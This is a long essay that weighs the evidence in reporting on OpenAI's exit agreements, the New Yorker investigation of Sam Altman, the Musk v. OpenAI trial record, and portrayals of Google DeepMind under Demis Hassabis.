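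By signing the papers, Altman formally approved the company's power to cancel vested equity, 13 months before he wrote that he had not known about it. If he read them carefully, his statement was false. But executives sign long agreements prepared by their lawyers, and a signature doesn't show which pages the signer read. Gizmodo went too far in reporting that the documents suggested Altman knew. They show that he had ample opportunity to know, and as chief executive he had a duty to find out.

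The signatures are even weaker evidence that Altman knew of the ban on criticism. Vox described the April 2023 incorporation papers as requiring departing employees to sign a general release. The promise not to disparage OpenAI was in the release itself, which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed. Altman could have read the incorporation papers in full and still assumed that a general release was just a promise not to sue.

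The documents are more damaging to Kwon. As general counsel, the company's top lawyer, he signed the letter to departing employees, which is short and has a plain sentence about losing vested units. He may have signed a standard form without thinking about it. The published copy is dated only 2024, so readers cannot tell whether he signed before or after his team noticed the problem. But if he overlooked that sentence, he has a weaker excuse than a chief executive who skims a long legal agreement.

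Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. In reply, Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not answer the question. His silence is not an admission, but he passed up a good opportunity to give an innocent explanation, if there was one.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

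Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. This makes it more credible that he believed what he said about Altman, but his opinion is not new evidence, because he based it on events the public had also seen. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes him as writing that "this course of events" had led him to his belief, meaning Altman's denial and the later appearance of documents with Altman's signature. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* records that the judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. She did not rule on whether Markov was right.

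### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did more for former staff after the second report than it had promised after the first. It told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from the ones they had already signed. On May 23, it wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), based partly on that message, reported that the company was releasing most former employees from the clauses.

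The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. People who negotiate a mutual promise tend to be senior, so the exception may have applied to some of those with the most to tell. When the second Vox report came out, OpenAI had also not yet promised to let people who refused to sign or who criticized it take part in tender offers. Former employees told Piper they were nervous that the incorporation documents still gave the company many ways to punish them.

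It was also hard to tell who had received the message. *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee got it, and speculated that OpenAI might have left out prominent safety researchers. The post offered no evidence of this, but the suspicion was difficult to disprove because anyone still bound by the old agreement could not safely say so.

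*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested a remedy based on the warrant canary, a company's public statement that it has never had to hand over customer data under a secret government order. If the company receives such an order, it can legally remove the statement, and attentive customers will infer what happened. Similarly, former OpenAI employees who were free to criticize the company could say so publicly, and readers could then treat the others' silence with more caution.

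### Why the 2023 profiles missed it

Andersen does not mention exit terms in his profile or identify any of his sources as a former employee. Levy's cover story appeared eight months before Vox first reported the terms, so he presumably did not know about them either. Neither deserves much blame, because a reporter who has just met the people building GPT-4 is unlikely to ask what they will have to sign when they quit, and many of them could not have answered. The people who could answer had already left and promised to keep the terms secret. If Altman's statement is true, even he could not have told a reporter about them.

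More time at OpenAI would probably not have helped Andersen learn about the exit terms. Andersen's article opens with Altman talking at headquarters on a Monday morning in April 2023. The incorporation documents that gave the company the power to take back former employees' equity are dated April 10, one of the four Mondays that month. Andersen may have met with Altman on the same day that Altman approved that power.

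Independent reporters did not find the terms quickly either. According to Kwon, the equity provision had existed since 2019, the year of Hao's visit. Hao interviewed former employees, but the public learned of the provision only when Piper obtained a contract. Reporters needed a source willing to risk showing them the document, as well as independence from the company.

The agreements probably also affected the profiles in a way neither writer could have noticed. When executives tell a reporter that they take safety seriously, an obvious check is to ask people who quit. If those people decline to talk or offer only pleasant generalities, the reporter may reasonably conclude that they have little to complain about. A promise not to disparage the company leaves former employees free to praise it, so the comments a reporter can collect will be more favorable than their actual opinions.

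The enthusiasm Andersen and Levy saw may still have been real. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. They also had a financial motive because, as Platformer pointed out, the company's commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were only pretending to want him back.

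The agreements probably suppressed criticism from some parts of the company more than others. Most of the twelve former employees who tried to join Musk's case had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy. Twelve volunteers are a small, self-selected group, but if they are at all typical, the agreements hid the views of people who had worked on the dangers of AI more than those of other employees. Levy could hear in the café that safety excited the researchers less than building AGI did. Some of the people best placed to tell him whether that affected the company's decisions may already have left and signed the agreements.

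## The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman and the trial evidence of 2026

When Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz started reporting on Sam Altman for The New Yorker, around late 2024, OpenAI had already released most of its former employees from their promises not to criticize it. Many people who knew Altman still did not want to be named. In the Verge interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that his sources became much more open over the next eighteen months, and he blamed cowardice for most of their earlier silence. He said that whistleblowers in his national security stories had risked prosecution, while many people in AI were prominent, had thriving businesses and risked little by talking. The charge of cowardice seems fair to the investors and former directors among his sources, but less fair to an engineer with most of her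 savings in OpenAI equity.

"Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" appeared on April 6, 2026, and ran to about 16,000 words. Farrow and Marantz started with OpenAI's brief removal of Altman in 2023 and asked more broadly whether the people closest to him could rely on what he told them, including about safety.

### How Farrow and Marantz built the article

Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow told The Verge that the true number was much higher and that they had decided to understate it. They also obtained two large sets of internal documents. One was some 70 pages of memos about Altman that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had compiled for his fellow directors. People in Silicon Valley called them "the Ilya memos" and passed them around, but nobody had published them. Tech Brew reported that the other set ran to more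 than 200 pages and included notes Dario Amodei took while he led safety work at OpenAI. Amodei later left to found Anthropic, and Sutskever also started an AI company.

All of that material was unauthorized, but Altman also cooperated. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with both writers, Farrow said they had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times. Toward the end, Farrow spent many hours on the phone with him. Farrow told The Verge that he left some material out because Altman had argued well against it, or because it would have been sensational even if true.

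A reporter who listens like this will make fewer mistakes, but readers cannot tell what Altman talked Farrow out of. Farrow and Marantz describe Altman as exceptionally good at making people feel that he shares their concerns, and they presumably kept that in mind.

The interviews also gave the reporters material that leaks could not. Farrow asked Altman what it was like to have so many colleagues call him a liar, and whether he had talked about it in therapy. Altman said he had tried therapy and liked it, and that he liked breath work. Farrow found the answers shallow. But Altman acknowledged that his wish to please people and avoid conflict had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, and said he was moving past it. Farrow came away thinking that Altman was not a villain and often believed what he was saying at the time.

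Neither writer claimed to have found one decisive piece of evidence. Marantz told WNYC that if the memos had contained a simple smoking gun, the public would have heard about it long before. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the two writers calling the documents "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the incidents were trivial. Colleagues remembered that Altman claimed to be a champion ping-pong player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking.

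One misunderstanding about a safety review proves little, but twenty involving the same person are hard to explain away. That reasoning depends on the incidents being separate and on the witnesses having learned of them separately. In a small industry where everyone has discussed the same man for years, a hundred interviews may contain far fewer independent observations.

### What they found about safety and oversight

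The investigation's best-documented finding concerns safety approvals. According to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but when a director asked for the paperwork, the assurance turned out to be wrong. Sutskever wrote in his memos that Altman had also played down the need for safety approvals to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and cited the company's general counsel. When Murati asked the general counsel, he said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

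A document from the time therefore supports the account of the exchange with Murati. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, supports the broader complaint. She said publicly in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). She had a reason to defend the firing, but she made the claim under her own name two years before the article.

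Altman's general explanation is that he was too eager to please. That might be why he told Murati something convenient, but it doesn't explain why he attributed it to a lawyer she could easily ask. He could also have misunderstood the lawyer. Either way, OpenAI's safety process at the time depended a good deal on one executive's word, although the lab tells the public it tests its models carefully.

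The "country plan" is more alarming and less certain. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a discussion for the legal site Lawfare, covers it among other national security concerns. Farrow told WNYC that people at the highest levels of OpenAI had entertained selling AGI to the highest international bidder, playing the United States, China and Russia against one another. Some employees threatened to quit. The evidence he described was the recollection of critics inside the company, one of whom called the idea insane.

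OpenAI answered that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and nothing came of it. Marantz said OpenAI also argued that staff had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. In both answers, OpenAI concedes that the conversation took place. The dispute is over how serious it was, and memory is a poor guide to that because someone who was horrified in a meeting will remember a plan, while the person who proposed it may remember thinking aloud.

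Farrow and Marantz also reported that the law firm WilmerHale wrote no report on its investigation of OpenAI. Directors who had fired Altman had agreed to leave the board on condition that someone investigate what had happened. WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud, had produced published reports hundreds of pages long. Farrow said the firm delivered its findings on OpenAI only in oral briefings. OpenAI gave the public only an 800-word press release, which described a breakdown in trust.

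Altman told the writers he believed that everyone who joined the board afterward had received the briefing. An unnamed person with direct knowledge said this was a lie. Farrow conceded that Altman might have been misinformed. The directors concerned could settle the question by saying whether anyone briefed them.

Written records would not always help. Farrow described a director who apparently wanted to vote against making OpenAI a for-profit company. A lawyer at the meeting warned that a "no" might attract too much scrutiny, and the record shows an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. The document supports the company and the other account depends on memory, so a reader who always trusted documents over witnesses would side with OpenAI without learning whether the record was accurate.

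The New Yorker's writers had both a named source and a document for their account of OpenAI's changing attitude to safety. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote to the board that OpenAI was going off the rails on its safety mission. He made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in 2024, and the letter shows that he had also raised it inside the company. OpenAI disbanded his team. According to Gizmodo's account of the article, AGI became something of a rallying cry at the company after Altman's return, with the slogan "feel the AGI" on merchandise around its offices.

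Altman answered that his views had evolved as circumstances changed. Leaders are entitled to change their minds, and Farrow thought the point was not totally unfair. Marantz objected that Altman had redefined the problem without citing any research that made him less worried. Altman once wrote that AI with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity, but now his example of the same problem was social media algorithms that waste people's time.

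### How Altman and OpenAI responded

OpenAI said much of the article revisited familiar events through "anonymous claims and selective anecdotes sourced from people with clear agendas". The company had bought TBPN, a technology talk show, while the magazine was fact-checking the article.

At 3:45 a.m. on April 10, four days after The New Yorker published its investigation, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. That afternoon Altman responded to the article in a long statement, which he posted with a photograph of his family. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted the statement at length. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that someone had told him it came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He said he had brushed this aside but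 now thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

NonZero Newsletter took this as a suggestion that the article had helped cause the attack, which it attributed to an anti-AI extremist. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* was sympathetic to Altman but pointed out that he and other AI executives had spent a decade describing the technology in existential terms. That objection is reasonable, since someone could have come to fear that AI would destroy humanity without reading The New Yorker.

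In the same post, Altman wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had handled the conflict with the old board. He apologized to people he had hurt, but did not concede that he was dishonest. A colleague who has received a false assurance may be unable to tell whether it came from conflict aversion or dishonesty, and this may be why Altman and his critics can describe the same events so differently.

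### Criticisms of the method

OpenAI was right that many of the sources had agendas. Amodei runs one of its main competitors. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company, was suing it. Farrow said he received nearly a dozen calls from government officials, investment firms and rivals about allegations concerning Altman's private life. He also said that intermediaries of Musk, some of whom Musk paid, were circulating dossiers. The most serious claim was of sexual misconduct with minors. Farrow looked into it for months, found no evidence, and reported in the article that it appeared to be untrue.

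This is the best evidence that the two writers did not just print what Altman's enemies gave them. Their other claims may be less well founded, because a reporter can look for victims, records and witnesses to a crime but has much less to go on when the accusation is insincerity. Amodei's notes are less compromised than his present job suggests, because he took them while he worked at OpenAI, before he had a company that would benefit from them. They still record only his side of his disagreements with Altman.

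The anonymous sources are a harder problem, as in the account of Altman's time at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in and trains startups. Altman ran the firm before he left to run OpenAI full-time. Citing interviews with several founders and partners and material from the time, Farrow and Marantz wrote that the partners' mistrust had led to his removal. They also reported that Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders, had told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

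Graham publicly denied the removal and disputed the meaning of the quotation. He said that he and his wife and fellow founder, Jessica Livingston, had only asked Altman to choose between the two jobs. He recalled a partner telling him, after Altman resigned, that some partners were unhappy. He recalled replying that this contradicted Altman's assurances to the founders, which meant that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". In this version, Graham was offering lying as one of two explanations for a single statement rather than describing a habit.

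John Gruber compared the two accounts in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), on his technology blog Daring Fireball. He noticed that Graham kept insisting nobody had fired Altman but never said that Altman was honest. The omission is conspicuous, as Gruber thought, but someone's failure to volunteer praise is weak evidence. The New Yorker article gives good reason to believe that some partners were unhappy with Altman and wanted him out. Its evidence for Graham's exact words is weaker, because the people who reported them are unnamed and Graham remembers saying something different.

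A month later Gruber (2026) also objected that The New Yorker had quoted Graham on Altman's character without mentioning that Y Combinator owned part of OpenAI. A source told Gruber that the stake was about 0.6 percent, which would be worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. Gruber then wrote that Graham personally had billions at stake, which does not follow, because Graham owns only some of Y Combinator. The New Yorker should still have disclosed the stake. It gives Graham a reason to be kind to Altman in public, so it counts against his denial more than against the harsh remark that colleagues say he made in private.

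Some of the most quotable lines are the least useful as evidence. Aaron Swartz, a programmer who joined Y Combinator alongside Altman and died in 2013, had reportedly warned friends that Altman was "a sociopath" who could never be trusted. Gruber knew Swartz and gave his opinion considerable weight. For anyone else, the warning is a decade-old memory of Swartz's opinion, and it describes no event that a reporter could check. That makes it much weaker evidence than the note about the general counsel's confusion.

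Farrow and Marantz added the wording of internal documents and Altman's replies to earlier reporting, which makes old claims about him easier to test. Before April 2026, most readers had to take such claims on trust. Fortune (2025), for example, had described reports, including one by Karen Hao in The Atlantic, that Murati and Sutskever had questioned Altman's fitness to lead OpenAI. The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) complained that there was very little new in Farrow and Marantz's article, and the outline was certainly familiar.

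### Why court evidence is different

Three weeks after the article appeared, a trial began in Oakland, California, where Altman, Musk and other important figures in OpenAI's history testified under oath. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR that Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

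A company chooses what to show an invited reporter and a leaker chooses what to leak, but in a lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including ones its opponent would prefer to keep private. Many are emails written years before the dispute by people who never expected a stranger to read them. These emails can still be boastful or mistaken, but the people who wrote them could not have tailored them to a later dispute.

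Testimony is less reliable than old emails, since witnesses know what is at stake. But a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, and the opposing lawyer can press for an answer in a way that no reporter can. Altman, for example, could end a call with Farrow whenever he liked. A trial also lets the other side read out the rest of an email if a lawyer reads out only half.

Lawyers also select evidence, and they do so to win. Musk was both the plaintiff and a competitor, and his intermediaries had been circulating false or flimsy stories about Altman. The case was about promises to a donor, so much about OpenAI's working culture was relevant only if it bore on those promises or on a witness's credibility. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that hours of questions centered on Altman's integrity. Most of those questions came from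 people who wanted the jury to think badly of him.

### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

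Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken promises to Musk or misused his donations, or whether, as OpenAI countered, Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

Musk said he would appeal. In a post quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, he called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and claimed that the only remaining question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He was right that the jury had not cleared them, but it had not found that they stole anything either. People had expected the verdict to depend on whether jurors believed Musk or Altman, but the jury did not have to decide that to reach it.

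### What the record did to earlier reporting

The evidence is more useful than the verdict for checking what reporters had published, and some of the most useful came out before the trial. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken outside court) on October 1, 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors and that its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had written another memo about Brockman, which may be why The New Yorker's total was higher. So the memos were real and expressed what Sutskever believed at the time.

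He also testified that most of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of her information with the other people involved, including her claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. This matters for the argument from accumulation because a reader of the memo might think Sutskever had independently noticed the same failings as Murati, when in some places he was repeating what she had told him. Murati may still be right, and the general counsel's reply remains good evidence. But the memo cannot serve as a second source for Farrow and Marantz's account of Y Combinator, and the trial did not settle whether they or Graham had described Altman's departure correctly.

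The lawsuit also produced evidence about the OpenAI that Hao visited in 2019. She thought its founding ideals had eroded under pressure. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's public launch, Sutskever emailed Musk and other leaders that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the lab did not have to share its science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 in response to Musk's first lawsuit.

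The email strongly supports Hao's main point, that OpenAI was less open than it claimed to be. It also corrects her chronology. Some of the founders expected almost from the beginning to become more secretive, rather than starting out fully committed to openness and slowly giving it up under financial pressure. Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruiting. Hao's sources in 2019 could describe the change they had seen, but many of them would not have known that their leaders had planned for it.

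The most striking exhibit about money was Brockman's private journal. In late 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, and that if they turned it into a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI responded that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively and that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it. The journal shows that Brockman saw the conflict between the mission and the money more than a year before Hao asked him about spending billions of dollars on AGI. His 12-second pause may therefore have had less to do with unfamiliarity with the subject than she assumed.

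Hao has said that the trial vindicated her. The emails and the journal largely support that claim about her description of OpenAI, but the verdict does not, because the jurors never considered whether the founders had betrayed their mission. They found only that Musk had waited too long to sue, which implies that he knew, or should have known, enough about OpenAI's commercial plans to do so years earlier. He had seen some criticism of the lab by February 2020, when he responded to Hao's profile on Twitter hours after it came out, saying that OpenAI should be more open.

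## Google DeepMind in an authorized film, a biography and outside reporting

Musk and Altman set up OpenAI in 2015 partly as a rival to DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought the year before. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, ran it until August 2026. He had been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of the longest accounts of his lab come from people he gave access to it, the filmmaker Greg Kohs and the writer Sebastian Mallaby. Both finished their work before the summer of 2026, when employees speaking anonymously described a much unhappier lab.

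### Who made *The Thinking Game*

Kohs spent ten years at NFL Films, where he looked for emotional moments around football stadiums, and later did commercial work for Google. DeepMind then invited him to record the development of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, and the footage became a 2017 documentary. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal article, traces *The Thinking Game* to Hassabis asking Kohs how one would document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project.

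Kohs and his producer, Gary Krieg, worked inside the lab from 2018 to 2024, compared with Hao's three days at OpenAI. The two filmmakers could enter secure areas of the London headquarters that DeepMind hid even from some of its staff, and Kohs filmed Hassabis on his commute and at home between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

Google paid for the production and kept the copyright, so the film is closer to a commissioned work than to an authorized visit. The Express Tribune does not say who had final cut. Even without final cut, a copyright owner can usually decide whether and where the public sees a film. Kohs also had a reason to keep DeepMind's trust, since his first film there had led to the second.

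The film premiered in New York on June 7, 2024, according to the Tribeca Festival's *The Thinking Game*, and reached British cinemas in March 2025. Google released it free on DeepMind's YouTube channel in late November 2025 to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) reported that Hassabis had announced 200 million views after four weeks. By mid-January, the total was approaching 300 million.

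The 83-minute documentary, much of it about protein structures, averaged about seven million views a day in that first month. The Express Tribune attributes the views to the film's emotional pull and does not discuss whether Google paid to promote it. Google owns YouTube, where advertisers can pay to show people a video, and some of those paid plays count as views. The film therefore appeared on a very large number of screens, but the total doesn't measure how many people chose it or watched to the end.

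### The lab on film

Video Highlight's *The Thinking Game* and Deciphr AI's *The Thinking Game*, two machine-made guides to the film, describe its scenes in order. Early on, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg look for investors who will back them without a plan for making money. Their team teaches a program to play the video game Pong by telling it only that points are good. It plays badly at first but beats people within three months. Google buys the company, and AlphaGo defeats the Go champion Lee Sedol. The film also goes back to a chess tournament in Liechtenstein where Hassabis, aged about 12, decided chess was not worth his whole life.

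The second half is mostly about AlphaFold. DeepMind enters CASP, a contest every two years in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have already measured. It beats the runner-up by nearly 50 percent, but its predictions are still too unreliable to help biologists. One researcher says the team was "the best in the world at a problem the world's not good at" and adds, "We knew we sucked." The team tries again, works from home through the 2020 lockdown, and struggles with a coronavirus protein called ORF8. Then the organizers write to say that the team is far ahead of everyone else. In a meeting, Hassabis casually suggests predicting the shape of every known protein and giving the results away.

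The film's best evidence about lab culture is its footage of the team's failure midway through. Kohs was filming before anyone knew whether AlphaFold would work, so he captured the researchers' disappointment as it happened, rather than as they remembered it after succeeding. Few reporters see a research team at that stage. The researchers on screen are ambitious and frank about their mistakes, and it is hard to believe they were performing for the camera for five years.

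The choice of people is narrower. Film Review Daily lists twelve people in *The Thinking Game*, and at least nine are Hassabis, his relatives, or people who had worked for DeepMind or Google. The list does not include Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, who left and now runs AI at Microsoft.

Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Leslie Felperin of The Guardian called the film a "competent, fluent documentary" but found it somewhat like a "corporate video", according to a copy of the film's Wikipedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily thought it "an honest account" that never became propaganda. The Rotten Tomatoes page for *The Thinking Game* carries two reviews that each gave the film four stars out of five. In one, Victoria Luxford of City AM wrote that the film would not calm anyone's fears about misuse but did convey the intentions behind the technology.

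The harshest review of *The Thinking Game*, from Next Best Picture, gave the film two out of ten. Its critic wrote that films of this kind "play like advertisements" and complained that opponents of AI appear only in a few short snippets. He plainly disliked AI before he saw the film, and he seems to have mistaken AlphaFold for a chatbot. But his complaint about the snippets has merit. Several people in the film voice worries about AI, but many of them are building it, and viewers are likely to sympathize more with a worried developer than with someone who thinks the developer should stop.

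### Mallaby's terms for *The Infinity Machine*

Mallaby is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and had already written books on hedge funds and venture capital. He worked on his biography of Hassabis for nearly four years and published it in spring 2026. At the launch, he estimated that he had spent about 35 hours with Hassabis, according to the transcript in the Council's *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* says most of these conversations seem to have taken place in a North London pub near Hassabis's family home.

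Mallaby also spoke to about 100 other people in and around DeepMind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* says they included rivals, academic mentors and an estranged co-founder (presumably Suleyman). Some had worked with Altman, whom Mallaby did not interview. Penguin's *The Infinity Machine* advertises "hundreds of hours" of interviews, which must be the total for everyone he interviewed.

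Mallaby was unusually open about the terms. Hassabis could read the manuscript and comment, but Mallaby told him that the book was independent and that he was "not promising to change a comma". Hassabis could object to a sentence but, unlike a source with quote approval, could not block it. Mallaby had made the same arrangement with Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who found his biography accurate, though not always positive.

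He did object to one chapter, about his long-running attempts to get DeepMind out of Google, and Mallaby published it anyway. This is good evidence that the arrangement worked, though readers cannot tell what smaller changes resulted from what Mallaby called a "full and frank discussion". Readers face the same uncertainty about the material Farrow dropped after talking to Altman.

The book has other unflattering material. Mallaby said at the book's launch that Hassabis's first company, the video game maker Elixir Studios, failed because Hassabis demanded too much of his engineers. Colleagues called him "the Jedi" because he could make people believe almost anything. When a demonstration crashed at the industry's biggest festival, he told such a good story that investors still funded the game. Readers might want to keep this persuasiveness in mind when they weigh what he told his biographer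 about his intentions.

Mallaby has clearly thought about that danger. He believes that Hassabis sincerely cares about safety, and he told the audience a story to show that he had not just accepted what he was told. A friend of Mallaby's, a publisher with no technical training, met Hassabis at a child's birthday party and advised him to make two AI systems compete against each other. Hassabis, whose programs had been playing against themselves for years, said it was a very good idea. The story shows that Hassabis is kind to strangers, but it is not much evidence about safety, since a polite man can still take large risks with a technology.

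At the launch, Mallaby examined the central contradiction more closely, that Hassabis calls AI dangerous but keeps making it more powerful. He considered calling this hypocrisy, but thought staying involved might be legitimate because the race would continue if Hassabis left to become a professor. Other lab leaders, including some Mallaby admires less, could defend themselves the same way.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) said such rich insider accounts are rare and thought the book made neither Google nor OpenAI look better than the other. It mainly criticized Mallaby for saying little about how DeepMind's discoveries end up in Google's services. A LessWrong post, also titled *Book review*, called the book a very good history of DeepMind that documents some of Hassabis's downsides. The reviewer noted that Hassabis wants to be both a pure scientist and a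 pivotal figure in history, and that Mallaby never says whether one man can be both.

The story of DeepMind's work on trading seems to have become exaggerated in the retelling. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's interview on the talk show that OpenAI bought, says that Hassabis "secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind". Former employees described a more modest project to reporters in 2025. More than 20 people worked on using AI for trading, and the program sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis was more interested in other things and the project faded away.

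### What employees said in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis announced that he was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind, formed when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI group in California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations without the title of chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described upbeat memos from both men and from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Company sources also told Axios that low morale was part of the reason the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was by then months late.

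Five days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) gave a fuller account in Fortune, based on interviews with three current employees and one former employee. All four said that having to catch up with rivals twice in less than five years had hurt morale. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people burn out when every week is an emergency. Three engineers thought power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence.

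Google responded to almost every point. Its spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom. On burnout, Google replied that AI was an intensely competitive field and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Those statements did not contradict the engineer's account, since someone can be excited about their work and still be exhausted.

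Four people are a small sample, and their mood in the week their boss stepped down may not have been typical. The Axios report adds a little support if its sources were different people. Nolan's account of the quarrel over military work is better supported, because much of the quarrel happened in public and under people's own names.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for anything the government could legally do. More than 580 Google staff, including some senior researchers at DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote publicly that the contract's restrictions were "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He said he had first spent months objecting internally and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean,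 then Google's chief scientist.

Some London staff began trying to unionize in May, the first formal attempt at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The spokesperson said the process was at an early stage and that Google would negotiate in good faith. Nolan also wrote that many employees had barely noticed the Pentagon deal, so the letter is evidence of a serious dispute but not of what most of the lab thought.

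### The same years in three versions

| Years | *The Thinking Game* | Mallaby, in his book or at its launch | Outside reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | DeepMind joins Google and keeps its independence | Hassabis makes long attempts to get out of Google | Leaders tell staff in 2017 that they plan to break away |
| 2018–2020 | Researchers fail, regroup and solve protein folding | Hassabis replaces a team leader who calls the goal impossible | Hassabis tells staff to pick problems big enough for a Nobel |
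| 2022–2025 | Filming continues until 2024 | Hassabis calls ChatGPT's launch "war", and the merged lab overtakes OpenAI | Gemini 3 takes the lead, but the lab neglects coding |
| 2025–2026 | The film reaches YouTube with a promise about military surveillance | Hassabis prefers to press for safety behind the scenes | Google drops a pledge on weapons and signs the Pentagon deal |

The accounts differ most on the first period. In the film, Hassabis recalls that the sale let DeepMind "run independently, in London". He did have a good deal of freedom, and Mallaby said Google came to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on the London lab. But DeepMind spent years trying to leave the arrangement, which suggests dissatisfaction with it. Hodson had already asked who was in charge in an earlier magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*. The film leaves this struggle out, which makes the relationship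 look settled. Someone who knew only the film would have been puzzled in August 2026 to find engineers upset about losing their independence.

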